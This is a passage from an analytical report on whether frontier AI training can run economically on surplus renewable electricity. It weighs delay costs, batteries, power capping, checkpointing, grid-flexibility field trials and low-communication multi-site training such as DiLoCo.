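Miners behave as these figures suggest they would. Inside Climate News' *How a Data Center Company Uses Stranded Renewable Energy* describes IREN, a company with Bitcoin and AI sites in Texas, which buys surplus power from the wholesale market and turns its computers off when prices are high. Interruptions also disrupt mining less than training, because each guess is independent of the others. A miner can switch off half its machines without holding up the rest, and it has no half-finished result to save.

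### The cost of finishing late

The analysis so far has assumed that an hour of computing is worth the same whenever it takes place. But a developer racing its rivals loses more than chip time when a run takes longer.

Chip time alone makes delay expensive. A 300 MW cluster has about 214,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each, and owning them costs $5.9 million a day at the illustrative K of $1.14 per accelerator-hour. Its electricity costs $360,000 a day at $50/MWh. Free power for a 100-day run would save $36 million, which is what the chips cost in about six days. A developer therefore loses money if waiting for free power adds a week to the run.

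Epoch AI has argued that fast progress also sets a longest run worth starting. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time to compute, but it commits the developer to the chips, methods and budget of an earlier day. If the computing power that a developer can bring to a run grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the fixed date does an amount of work proportional to

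L × exp(−gL)

The amount of computing a training run completes by a fixed end date is greatest when L = 1/g, where L is the run's length in years and g is the continuous annual growth rate of the computing power available to new runs. If computing power doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the best length is about 17 months. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has observed, it is about eight months. A developer that starts a longer run completes less computing by the same date than one that waits for better equipment.

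Running only on surplus power multiplies the work done by the availability, u, but leaves the best run length unchanged, so a developer cannot make up for idle hours by extending the run indefinitely. A 100-day run would take nearly four years if it used only California's negative-priced hours, far beyond either limit. At 54% availability, the run would stay within both limits, but the model would come out 85 days later.

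Rivals can make a lot of progress in 85 days. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. At that pace, the best models' time horizons grow by about 70% in 85 days. It is hard to say how much revenue a developer would lose by being that late, but the loss would have to be very small for the electricity savings to make up for it.

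### Three data centres in California

Yu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about surplus power. They compared three 20 MW data centres: one in Silicon Valley on ordinary grid power, one in Fresno County on curtailed solar power, and one in Fresno County with a battery that can deliver 10 MW for four hours. All three rent space to tenants, who bring their own computers and pay for the electricity they use.

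| | Silicon Valley | Fresno County | Fresno County with battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $278.0 million | $183.5 million | $195.5 million |
| First-year running cost | $29.0 million | $25.9 million | $26.7 million |
| Lowest workable rent per MW per year | $2.00 million | $2.46 million | $2.71 million |
| Jobs completed in the simulation | 100% | 54% | 78% |

The study's summary puts the running costs of the Fresno site without a battery about 40% below those in Silicon Valley, but its cost table shows a difference of 11%. The table also includes a power bill of $18 million at roughly $86/MWh. That buys about 210,000 MWh, as much as a 20 MW data centre and its cooling use at full load all year. The financial model therefore describes a site that buys ordinary grid power much of the time. In the separate simulation of running only on surplus electricity, electricity costs per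 job fell by 90%, but nearly half the jobs never ran.

The simulation is also a weak basis for judging AI training. Yu and colleagues used records of virtual machines (rented slices of ordinary servers) from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and their program dropped any job that arrived when no curtailed power was available. The 54% is the share of jobs completed in one representative week, but the study also gives it as the share of hours in a year with surplus power, which is a different quantity. One week also cannot capture seasonal differences, such as those between April and December in California.

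The study's server costs look far too low for frontier training. In the study, servers for a 20 MW data centre cost $15 million to $60 million, depending on whether they use ordinary processors or GPUs. At 1.4 kW and $40,000 each, about 14,000 new accelerators would use 20 MW and cost about $570 million, almost ten times the top of that range. The same passage puts construction at about $10 million, but the study's detailed cost table lists $180 million for the Fresno site. The server figure does not affect that table, because the tenants own the computers, but it makes idling them look much cheaper than it is.

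A tenant that moves from Silicon Valley to Fresno pays about $460,000 more in rent per megawatt each year and saves $78,000 to $87,000 on electricity. A megawatt of frontier accelerators also costs $7.9 million a year before electricity, so a tenant that ran them only 54% of the time would waste 46% of that, or about $3.6 million.

Land and construction cost about $95 million less at the Fresno sites than in Silicon Valley. This advantage has little to do with surplus power, since a data centre running on grid power day and night would also benefit. The high rent comes from the assumption that a rural site would be only 30% full in its first year, so its few tenants would have to cover the loan payments. A developer that filled the whole site with its own computers would avoid that problem.

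### Batteries between the windows

A battery can store surplus midday power for use at night, which keeps the chips working and costs far less than leaving them idle. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the battery raised the share of jobs completed from 54% to 78%, but the total cost per job was still 21% higher than with grid power because the servers were idle too often. A larger battery did not help, because its extra cost exceeded the value of the extra jobs.

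A frontier developer would want a bigger battery because its chips are worth much more. Suppose surplus power is free for seven hours every day and a battery covers the other 17. Each accelerator would need about 24 kWh of storage. At Yu and colleagues' all-in battery cost of $300 per kWh, that is about $7,100 per accelerator, or 10 cents an hour over a 13-year battery life at a 7% annual cost of capital. The stored power would replace grid power worth an average of 5 cents an hour per accelerator, so the battery would lose money even if the surplus arrived every day, and in California most of it arrives in spring.

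Yu and colleagues cite forecasts that battery prices will fall from $250 per kWh in 2024 to $150 by 2030. That would bring the cost of storage close to 5 cents, excluding the electronics that connect the battery to the site. Storing daily surplus power would then roughly break even, but storing seasonal surplus would not.

The site would also need a much larger grid connection. A 300 MW cluster running around the clock on seven hours of surplus would have to take in a whole day's energy in that time, plus the roughly 10% a battery loses between charging and discharging. The site would draw about 1.1 GW at midday and nothing for the rest of the day. A load that large behind a congested line could use up the surplus and end the low price.

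Newkirk and colleagues studied data centres powered entirely by solar farms and batteries, with no grid connection. In West Texas, their cheapest design for 100,000 H100s supplies full power in 99% of hours at $270/MWh, more than three times the industrial rate in Epoch AI's model. The required size of such a system depends much more on the longest run of cloudy days than on average sunshine.

At a rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour, raising availability from 90% to 99% recovers about 22 cents' worth of computing per hour for each GPU. A GPU uses roughly one kWh in that hour, so a developer could pay about $200/MWh more for all its power and roughly break even. In Newkirk and colleagues' study, the extra solar panels and batteries needed for this increase cost less than that in every US climate zone except the one around Seattle. Going from 99% to 99.9% was not worth the cost in any zone. Developers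 therefore have reason to accept a few idle days a year, but not the months of idle time that would come from relying on surplus power alone.

### Buying the rest

A developer with a grid connection can use surplus power when there is some and buy ordinary power the rest of the time. Its chips never wait, and the cost of an hour becomes

K + e(uq + (1 − u)p)

This saves ue(p − q) per hour compared with paying the normal price throughout. If surplus power is free, the saving for the illustrative accelerator is about 4 cents per hour, or 3% of the total cost, at 54% availability. At 7.1% availability, it is half a cent, or 0.4%.

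Mixed supply is also better than waiting for free power, even above the break-even availability. Once the chips are in place, running one for another hour costs only 7 cents in electricity, while leaving it idle wastes $1.14 of its cost. A site with free power 94% of the time should therefore buy power for the other 6%. The break-even formula matters mainly for sites that have no other supply.

Even companies that specialise in surplus power supplement it with other sources. Inside Climate News reports that Soluna, which builds data centres next to wind, solar and hydro plants, first buys power that the plant would otherwise waste, at a low fixed price. It then buys power that the plant could have sold to the grid, and uses the grid itself only as a last resort. Its contracts with the plants used to last about five years and now average about ten, which gives it some protection if other buyers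 move in.

Zhou and Cavraro used a simulation to estimate how much a large AI company could save by following electricity prices more closely. They modelled three Californian sites with 210,000 GPUs in total, running training, inference and short jobs such as testing models. Each day, a program planned the work around the next day's hourly prices. Shifting work to cheaper hours cut the yearly electricity bill by 2.3%, or $1.5 million, even though total power use rose slightly. The saving reached about 7% in March and April and fell to about 1% from July to September. Other changes, mostly running chips at lower power when there were some to spare, brought the total saving to 6.3%, or about $4.1 million. At $2 an hour each, the same GPUs would rent for about $3.7 billion a year.

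Almost none of the saving came from training. At a value of $2 per GPU-hour, the program never postponed a training run, and the work that moved to midday was mostly short jobs with 6 to 24 hours to spare. The fleet had room for these jobs because about a quarter of its GPUs were free at any time. Moving a job to a GPU that would otherwise stand idle wastes no chip time, so it is worthwhile even for a small drop in the power price. A frontier run leaves no such spare capacity because it uses every accelerator its developer can assign to it.

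How much work a real fleet can delay is uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) followed 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters for 185 days. Zhou and Cavraro report that the work operators could cut back accounted for about 6% of the facilities' power on average. Planning with that average would overstate the power the fleet could dependably give up by 17% for an hour and by 47% for a whole day.

Grid operators might pay developers to move training into surplus hours, but the benefit to the grid looks small next to the value of the chips. *Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (2026) simulated this for every day of 2020 and found that coordinating training jobs with the grid avoided 47 GWh of curtailment and cut the cost of running the power system by $1.55 million, or 0.27%. The saving was about $33 per MWh of curtailment avoided, before any payments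 that campus operators might want for their chips' time. In Epoch AI's model, a data centre has about $1,115 of other costs for each MWh it uses.

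## Slowing and pausing a cluster: methods and field tests

Power prices alone rarely justify pausing new accelerators, but a grid operator may want a data centre to use less power when air conditioners strain the system on a hot afternoon or a power station has just failed. A developer may agree to such cuts in exchange for an earlier grid connection. The controls used to make these cuts would also let a cluster adjust its power use to match the available surplus.

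The table gives rough figures for each method. Real ones vary with the hardware and the job.

| Method | Speed | Depth of the cut | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap chip power | Seconds | About a quarter with a modest slowdown, more with a large one | The lost speed |
| Pause low-priority jobs | Seconds to minutes | About 70% of the paused servers' draw | The length of the pause, plus saving and restarting |
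| Move a job to fewer chips | Minutes | About 70% of the freed servers' draw | The freed chips' share, plus saving and restarting |
| Save and stop the whole run | About a minute | About 70%, or nearly all if the servers go off too | The length of the stop, plus saving and restarting |
| Switch to batteries | Under a second | Up to the site's whole draw from the grid, until they run down | None |
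| Switch to generators | Up to a minute or so | Up to the site's whole draw, while fuel lasts | None |

### Capping the chips

Software can lower an accelerator's power limit while the chip is working. The chip then reduces its clock frequency and its voltage. The power that its switching circuits use is roughly proportional to

frequency × voltage²

If a chip's voltage and clock frequency both fall by 10%, its switching power falls by 27%. Power use in other parts, such as memory, falls less, so the overall cut is smaller, but power usually still falls faster than speed at first.

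*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much power caps slow jobs on Nvidia A100 GPUs, which are rated at about 400 W. Caps near that level slowed jobs only slightly, and lower caps slowed them much more. Pre-training, the kind of work that fills the largest clusters, lost more speed at intermediate caps than inference or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples).

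A capped job keeps running, so there is nothing to save or restart. If a 25% power cut slows a run by 10% (an illustrative figure), the run loses 18 minutes of work during a three-hour cut. Capping is then worthwhile at less than half the power price that would justify a full pause.

The operator of a large training run has to cap all the chips about equally, because the faster ones have to wait for the slowest.

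### Pausing and shrinking jobs

Pausing a job saves more than capping its power, but by Ji and colleagues' figures it cuts a server's power by only 70%. An operator who wants to cut a cluster's power by 25% therefore has to pause about 36% of its servers, and the jobs on those servers make no progress until they resume.

An operator can also move a job to fewer chips. A large training run usually contains several copies of the model, each training on its own share of the data. Removing a quarter of the copies frees a quarter of the chips, and the run continues more slowly on the rest. The operator has to save the job and restart it in its new layout, which takes minutes.

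On a shared cluster, the least urgent jobs can absorb most of a reduction in power. A frontier run that fills its cluster leaves no such jobs to slow or pause, so its operator must cap the power of every chip, shrink the run or stop it.

### How often to save a checkpoint

With enough notice, an operator can save a checkpoint just before a pause and lose no finished work. A sudden stop erases all progress since the last checkpoint, so training programs save at regular intervals, though saving too often also wastes time.

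Let C be the time it takes to save, T the time between saves and M the average time between sudden stops. The share of time lost is roughly

C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is time spent saving. The second is work the cluster has to repeat, because a stop comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

Engineers know this as Young's formula. For an illustrative example, take a model with a trillion parameters and 14 bytes of data to save for each, or 14 terabytes in all. Storage that accepts 500 gigabytes a second takes about half a minute to write it. If hardware failures stop the run every three hours on average, the best interval is

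√(2 × 0.5 × 180) ≈ 13 minutes

Saving and repeated work then take up about 7.5% of the time. If each restart takes ten minutes, that adds another 5.6%. Many systems reduce the loss from saving and repeated work by copying the checkpoint into spare memory and writing it to storage while training continues. If training has to wait only three seconds for each checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints falls to about four minutes and this loss falls to 2.4%.

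The run in this example already has to recover from eight failures a day, so one unannounced stop a day at the grid's request would hardly change these figures. The average time between stops would fall from 180 minutes to 160, and the best interval between saves, with the slower saving method, would fall from 13.4 minutes to 12.6.

Saving a checkpoint before a planned stop takes half a minute, and restarting takes ten minutes. For the illustrative 300 MW cluster, that comes to about $43,000 of chip time. If the cluster sits idle for three hours, that costs another $730,000, so faster checkpoints do little to make pauses cheaper.

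Colangelo and colleagues treat the overhead of checkpoints as negligible because grid events are rare and training jobs often last for days or weeks. The overhead would still be small, at about 2.5% of the running time, for a cluster that ran through a seven-hour midday surplus and stopped once a day. But the median spell of curtailment in Texas lasted 15 minutes, and restarting would take two-thirds of that time.

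### Batteries and generators

Data centres usually have batteries that take over within a fraction of a second if the grid fails, and diesel generators that start before the batteries run down. An operator can use the same equipment, or a larger battery, to reduce the site's draw from the grid without slowing any chips. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, counts storage and paired generation as forms of flexibility, as well as shifting computing work.

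A battery that covers short cuts in grid power costs little compared with the cluster's accelerators. Reducing a 300 MW cluster's grid draw by 25% for three hours takes 225 MWh of storage. At the $300 per kWh that Yu and colleagues used, that storage costs about $68 million, less than 1% of what the accelerators cost.

Advocates of flexible data centres often propose cutting power use by 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Making that cut with power caps would cost the same cluster about $5 million a year in chip time, if the slowdown is 10%. The battery would cost about $8 million a year over a 13-year life at a 7% cost of capital, and pausing servers would cost about $17 million. The battery could also earn money the rest of the year, but it would run out in a cut longer than three hours. Generators can run for much longer, but they burn fuel, pollute the air and often need permits that limit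 their hours.

### Stopping too fast

Fast cuts help the grid when it asks for them, but an unplanned stop by a large cluster can cause an emergency. Supply and demand have to match from second to second. If a large load disappears, the spinning generators have more power driving them than customers are taking out, and they speed up. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, rises with them:

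frequency change per second = imbalance × normal frequency ÷ (2 × energy stored in spinning machines)

The spinning machines on a 50 Hz grid the size of Britain's could plausibly store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy. If a 1 GW campus on that grid suddenly stopped drawing power, the frequency would start to rise at about 0.17 Hz per second. It would be half a hertz too high after three seconds if no other plant cut its output.

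On 9 August 2019, a wind farm and a gas plant in Britain together lost 1.38 GW of output within seconds. According to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, the grid frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Automatic protection then disconnected about 1 GW of demand, cutting off 1.1 million customers. A training campus of similar size could cause an imbalance nearly as large in the opposite direction, because a single fault can stop every chip in the run, and restarting at full power would be just as abrupt.

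Training runs also produce smaller power swings, such as the brief dips whenever chips exchange results. Bonasia (2026), in *AI’s Erratic Power Consumption Damages Data Centres and Grids, Could Affect Households*, reports that such fluctuations are creating technical problems for data centres and grid operators. Batteries can smooth them, and software can lower or raise power caps in steps.

Utilities specify both how much a load may change and how fast. In Phoenix, they required the cluster to take 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 minutes to ramp back up. Afterwards, its power use had to stay below its level before the reduction, so that catching up on delayed work would not create a new peak.

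### Phoenix, May 2025

EPRI runs a programme called DCFlex, in which utilities, data-centre operators and technology companies test flexible loads in the field. Its trials in Phoenix, in London and between Virginia and Illinois are among the best documented. The Phoenix and London trials used Conductor, a program from the start-up Emerald AI. Conductor receives a request from the grid, predicts how less power would affect each job, and selects which jobs to cap or pause.

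The Phoenix cluster had 256 A100 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data centre, which would draw just over 100 kW at their rated power. On 1 and 3 May 2025, during the peaks of two local utilities, Conductor cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours. It also simulated a California emergency from August 2020, cutting power by 15% and then by a further 10%. The full trial included 212 jobs and 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours.

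Each job belonged to a tier that set how much it could slow down, on average, over three to six hours.

| Tier | Slowdown allowed | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Most inference |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% | Fine-tuning, some inference |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% | Pre-training, some fine-tuning and inference |

Every job stayed within its limit. Of the several policies tested with Conductor, using caps alone preserved the most work overall. Pausing the most flexible jobs first affected the fewest jobs but stopped those completely.

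The limits on slowdown were generous, however. The researchers used four mixes of jobs, which allowed an overall slowdown of between 25% and 38%, weighted by the number of GPUs in each tier. Pausing 36% of the servers for three hours of a six-hour experiment would have reduced the work done by only about 18%. The trial is good evidence that the software can control power accurately, but it does not show whether paying customers would accept such limits. Colangelo and colleagues say that customers would need an incentive, such as lower prices, to choose the more flexible tiers.

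The trial measured GPU power, but a data centre also uses a lot of power elsewhere, so the percentage cut for the whole facility would be smaller. In Epoch AI's breakdown for newer GB200 systems, facility power is 2.44 times GPU power. At that ratio, a 25% cut in GPU power would lower the facility's total by only about 10% if nothing else changed. Cooling and other equipment would also use somewhat less, so the actual cut would be between 10% and 25%.

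### London, December 2025

The London trial tested a wider range of requests. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a new data centre owned by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster drew 130 kW, including processors, storage and networking, and readings from Nebius's own meters helped to check the results. Over five days, EPRI and National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, sent the cluster 22 requests containing more than 200 separate targets for power and rate of change. The cluster met every target.

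Some requests to cut power came without warning. The cluster reduced its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in a replay of the 2019 British power failure, and by 40% in roughly a minute in another test. A third test simulated the surge in demand during a 2021 football match, when millions of viewers switched on kettles at about the same time, and the cluster's power fell as the simulated demand rose.

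Longer requests were for cuts of 10% to 40%, lasting two to ten hours. The ten-hour example in *Power-Flexible AI Factories* was a 10% cut, during which the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed. Lower-priority jobs ran later, at off-peak times. A 10% cut for ten hours is much easier to meet than a 40% cut for ten hours, and the ranges don't imply that any request combined the largest cut with the longest duration.

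The test closest to following surplus power used a signal based on the carbon emissions of Britain's power supply, updated every five minutes. The cluster used less power when emissions were high and more when they were low. A surplus power signal could work the same way and would often change at similar times, since wind and solar plants produce the surplus.

But the jobs in London were unusually easy to reschedule. The white paper lists fine-tuning jobs on open models such as Llama 3, and in most experiments some jobs started and finished several times an hour. When jobs are that short, the software can free up chips without interrupting anything by waiting for one job to end and delaying the next, which it can't do during a run that lasts for months.

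### Moving requests from Virginia to Illinois

With inference, an operator can also send requests to a different site. Williams and colleagues tested this with two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each had 80 H100 GPUs and drew 60 kW. Both ran the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a program routed each request based on how quickly the clusters were responding.

During a winter peak for Dominion Energy, the utility in Virginia, the researchers lowered the power limit on the Ashburn GPUs to 375 W each over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, 10% of the traffic moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer, too little to notice. Waiting times in Chicago rose briefly until the cluster there started using more GPUs.

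A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although the researchers call them live traffic. The result also depended on Chicago having spare GPUs, which would be expensive to keep idle just for that purpose. Moving a training run is harder because its chips depend on one another and its checkpoint must also be transferred.

### Larger projects and contracts

The next planned step is Aurora, a data centre in Virginia designed to vary its load. It is to draw nearly 100 MW, about 770 times as much as the London cluster. Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, expected it to start up before the end of 2026. At that size, software has to coordinate cooling as well as chips. Pumps and chillers keep removing heat after the chips slow down, so the site's total power may fall later than the computers' power does.

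Google already works with utilities on a larger scale through demand response, in which a customer agrees with a utility or grid operator to use less electricity when supply is short. Sivaram puts Google's demand-response portfolio across the United States at about a gigawatt. A portfolio of that size shows that such agreements are commercially practical for a large data-centre owner, but the figure does not separate AI training from Google's other computing.

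What a developer gives up depends on the terms of its agreement. In Great Britain, a customer with a non-firm connection may have to cut all its demand during faults or periods of heavy load, typically without payment. A flexibility contract pays the customer for a measured cut and sets the response time, rate of change, depth, duration and number of events a year. A frontier developer would probably prefer the contract because it could plan around a known maximum loss.

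Utilities are still working out standard terms. Silicon Valley Power, a municipal utility in California, has started what Sivaram describes as the first US programme for connecting flexible loads. But *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that utilities and data-centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines. *For data centers, demand flexibility is a responsibility* (Madaeni, 2026) argues that grid operators will trust data centres once flexibility becomes a firm commitment. That makes sense from the grid's side, because an operator can avoid building a power plant only if it can rely on data centres to cut demand when needed.

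### From shaving peaks to following surplus

No documented trial comes close to a frontier run that follows surplus power for months. A 300 MW cluster draws about 2,300 times as much power as the London cluster. The largest training job in the Phoenix workload mixes used 64 GPUs, while a frontier run uses hundreds of thousands. A delay that hardly matters with 64 GPUs can become serious at that scale, because every chip has to stop, reload and reconnect before any can continue.

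The mixes of jobs may also have been too favourable. In Phoenix, between 56% and 100% of the GPUs in each mix ran jobs that could slow down. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* suggests much less room in a real fleet, where operators could cut back work that used about 6% of the power. The figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of GPUs and the other a share of power, and operators may define flexible work differently. The gap is still large enough to make the Phoenix mixes a doubtful guide to a typical AI data centre.

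The depth and duration of the cuts matter most for surplus power. A 25% cut for 200 hours a year removes about 0.6% of a cluster's annual energy. A cluster that ran only on surplus power would lose 46% of its hours in Yu and colleagues' Fresno County case, and 93% if it ran only when prices were negative in California. Even the most flexible tier in Phoenix allowed only a 50% slowdown for a few hours. Repeated heating and cooling over months might also wear out equipment faster, which trials of a few days cannot show.

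Many of the people reporting these results have a stake in them. Emerald AI, which develops Conductor, employs ten of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors and 13 of the 18 on the later paper by Williams and colleagues. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* identifies Emerald AI as a portfolio company of both National Grid's and Nvidia's investment arms. There is little reason to doubt the measured cuts, since utilities set the targets in both main trials and the Phoenix results later appeared in *Nature Energy*, but the claims about what those cuts mean for much larger sites deserve more caution.

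National Grid suggests that data centres could return more than 2 GW to the grid, out of the 6 GW of data centres it expects in Britain by 2030. That is about a third, close to the size of the brief power reductions in London. Reaching it would require nearly every data centre to be as flexible as a small cluster running mostly short fine-tuning jobs.

### Ember's estimate

*Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, published by the energy think tank Ember in October 2026, gives a far lower figure. It estimates that only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity will be able to shift its load by 2030. In seven of the nine markets it examined, including Texas, California and the UK, shifting could reduce peak electricity demand by less than 0.6%. If the global share applied to Britain, 6 GW of data centres could shift less than 0.2 GW.

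Ember expects about 87% of data centre capacity in 2030 to run cloud services, company computing and AI inference, which have to respond to users immediately. Training is easier to delay, but it takes up the smallest part of global capacity. If the 3% that is flexible all came from the remaining 13%, it would be a little under a quarter of that share, close to the 25% cut in Phoenix. The difference between Ember's estimate and the field results may therefore have more to do with how many training clusters there will be than with what each can do.

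The 3% estimate could be too low. The Virginia–Illinois test suggests that some inference can move between sites without users noticing. Some inference also has no user waiting for it, such as processing documents overnight or producing attempts for reinforcement learning. Ember's *Data centres for grids* notes that data on data centres are limited, so the analysis relies on assumptions from other studies, which may overstate how much computing cannot wait.

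Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026 to seek faster grid connections for data centres that can reduce their demand when necessary. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists 18 further partners, including Anthropic, National Grid and several power producers. Sivaram, who runs Emerald AI, argues that the American grid is only about 50% used on average, and that moderate flexibility when it is most strained would make room for 100 GW of data centres.

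The alliance made this case six weeks before Ember published its estimate, but its definition of flexibility answers part of the objection. The alliance counts batteries and on-site generation as well as shifting or pausing work, and wants regulators to judge data centres by how much they relieve the grid. Ember also sees more potential in on-site generation, which it found could relieve the grid nearly five times as much as load shifting, according to EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026). The main difference is that Ember warns on-site generation may increase dependence on fossil fuels. Developers in Texas have already announced 40 GW of on-site generation for data centres.

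A European study by Agora Energiewende (2026) and the consultancy Deloitte supports the view that small, well-timed cuts are valuable. It modelled a rule requiring data centres to be flexible for just 120 hours a year, through workload shifting or backup supply such as batteries. By 2035, the rule would make 4 GW of fossil or other thermal power plants unnecessary and save €500 million a year. Only about 1 TWh of data-centre demand would change, so the saving is around €500 per MWh. If data centres received a good share of that saving, it would more than cover the cost of most of the caps and batteries in the earlier examples, but probably not the cost of pausing new chips.

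In the same study's more ambitious scenario, data-centre operators adjust about 20% of their yearly load, which Agora Energiewende finds would also help the grid absorb more renewable power. Öko-Institut's *Data centres and flexibility* is more cautious, concluding that useful potential exists but that operational and economic barriers limit it. For frontier training, the economic barrier is larger, because a developer can accept a slightly slower run for 120 hours a year, or buy a battery to avoid the slowdown, and still use ordinary power for the other 8,640 hours.

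## Training across several sites as surplus power moves

When surplus power runs out at one site, another site may still have some. A developer with clusters in several regions could let each one train whenever its local power is cheap, so the run rarely stops. Chips exchange results constantly during training, which is hard over long distances, although engineers have largely found ways around that. A bigger obstacle is that every site needs its own chips, which sit idle whenever the training is elsewhere.

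### Why the chips sit together

Developers usually combine three ways of dividing a large training run among chips, as *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside one layer. In pipeline parallelism, groups of chips each hold some of the layers and pass intermediate results along. In data parallelism, several full copies of the model train on different data and average their weight updates after every step.

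Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. Servers in a cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second, and an ordinary internet connection is about a thousand times slower than that. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism, which needs the most communication, inside a server and use the slower links for the other methods. Between distant sites they usually use data parallelism, because the copies of the model communicate only once per step.

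Sending proposed changes between sites once per step still takes a lot of bandwidth. If a model has a trillion parameters and each proposed change takes up 16 bits, a site has to send 16 terabits every step. With ten-second steps (an invented figure), that is a steady 1.6 terabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

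The copies also have to finish each step together. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham and colleagues. A remote site that ran out of surplus power would interrupt an ordinary run in the same way.

### Training apart and averaging

Low-communication training lets the copies drift apart for a while before combining them. The best-known version is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. A round has four steps:

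1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, for up to several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and the system averages these changes over all the sites.
4. The system applies the average change to the shared model and sends the result back to every site.

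In symbols, for M sites:

average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

new shared model = old shared model + average change, adjusted for momentum

Momentum carries part of the changes from earlier rounds into the current one. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00 and three sites end the round with 2.06, 2.10 and 2.14. The average change is 0.10, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 2.10. If earlier rounds also increased it, momentum moves it somewhat further. Douillard and colleagues found that using momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

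With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. At 500 steps per round, the trillion-parameter model above would need a connection of about 3.2 gigabits per second (Gbps) instead of 1,600 Gbps. At 24 steps per round, a setting Google used in 2026, it would need about 67 Gbps.

Copies of a model learn less efficiently when they train apart, but the evidence is mixed on how much. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study of DiLoCo, estimates that going from one group of chips to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Google's newer tests found almost no difference in quality for models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. But the largest of those tests by compute used roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times less than a frontier run, so the loss at frontier scale is unknown.

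Power makes up about 6% of the hourly cost of the illustrative accelerator. If low-communication training needs 6% more computing to reach the same quality, the extra computing cancels out the whole saving from free power, even before counting the cost of idle hours.

### Sites that come and go

In the original DiLoCo, all sites must finish each round together, so one that stops holds up the rest. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spread out the traffic by sending the model in pieces while training continued, but the sites still had to keep pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement.

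The system runs several separate clusters and a central program that holds the shared model. The model is split into 24 pieces, and at each step a cluster sends one piece and receives an updated one without pausing its training. The central program can proceed with a piece from only one cluster, but it waits briefly for others. It then averages the pieces it has received, giving more weight to clusters that have processed more data. A cluster that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from another cluster before it rejoins.

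Google designed this mainly to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight decoupled clusters spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after failures. Losing a site to a power shortage would affect the run similarly, except that the whole site would go offline at once and might stay offline until the next day.

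*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In simulations with eight data centres, the system needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism.

One of Google's experiments resembles training that follows surplus power. Four clusters trained a 2-billion-parameter model continuously, while extra clusters joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. Every run used the same total compute, half of it during the periods with extra chips. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

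| Extra chips when available | Running time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Running time, ordinary training | Share of the run with extra chips (Decoupled DiLoCo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.09 | 40% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 | 33% |
| 300% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 20% |

Ordinary training gained nothing until the number of chips had more than doubled, because adding distant chips slowed every step. Decoupled DiLoCo gained each time. Its running times match a simple formula, where s is the number of extra chips as a fraction of the permanent ones:

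running time = ½ + ½ ÷ (1 + s)

The formula doesn't account for the time needed to add or remove clusters, so the reported times are probably a best case. Model quality stayed about the same throughout.

Google calls this scavenging, and it assumes that the extra chips already exist and would otherwise be idle. A developer who bought chips only for this purpose would get a poor return. In the 300% case, they would sit idle for 80% of the run. Chips that serve users by day and are free at night could be used on a daily cycle, but solar surplus comes at midday, when those chips are probably busy.

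### The largest runs so far

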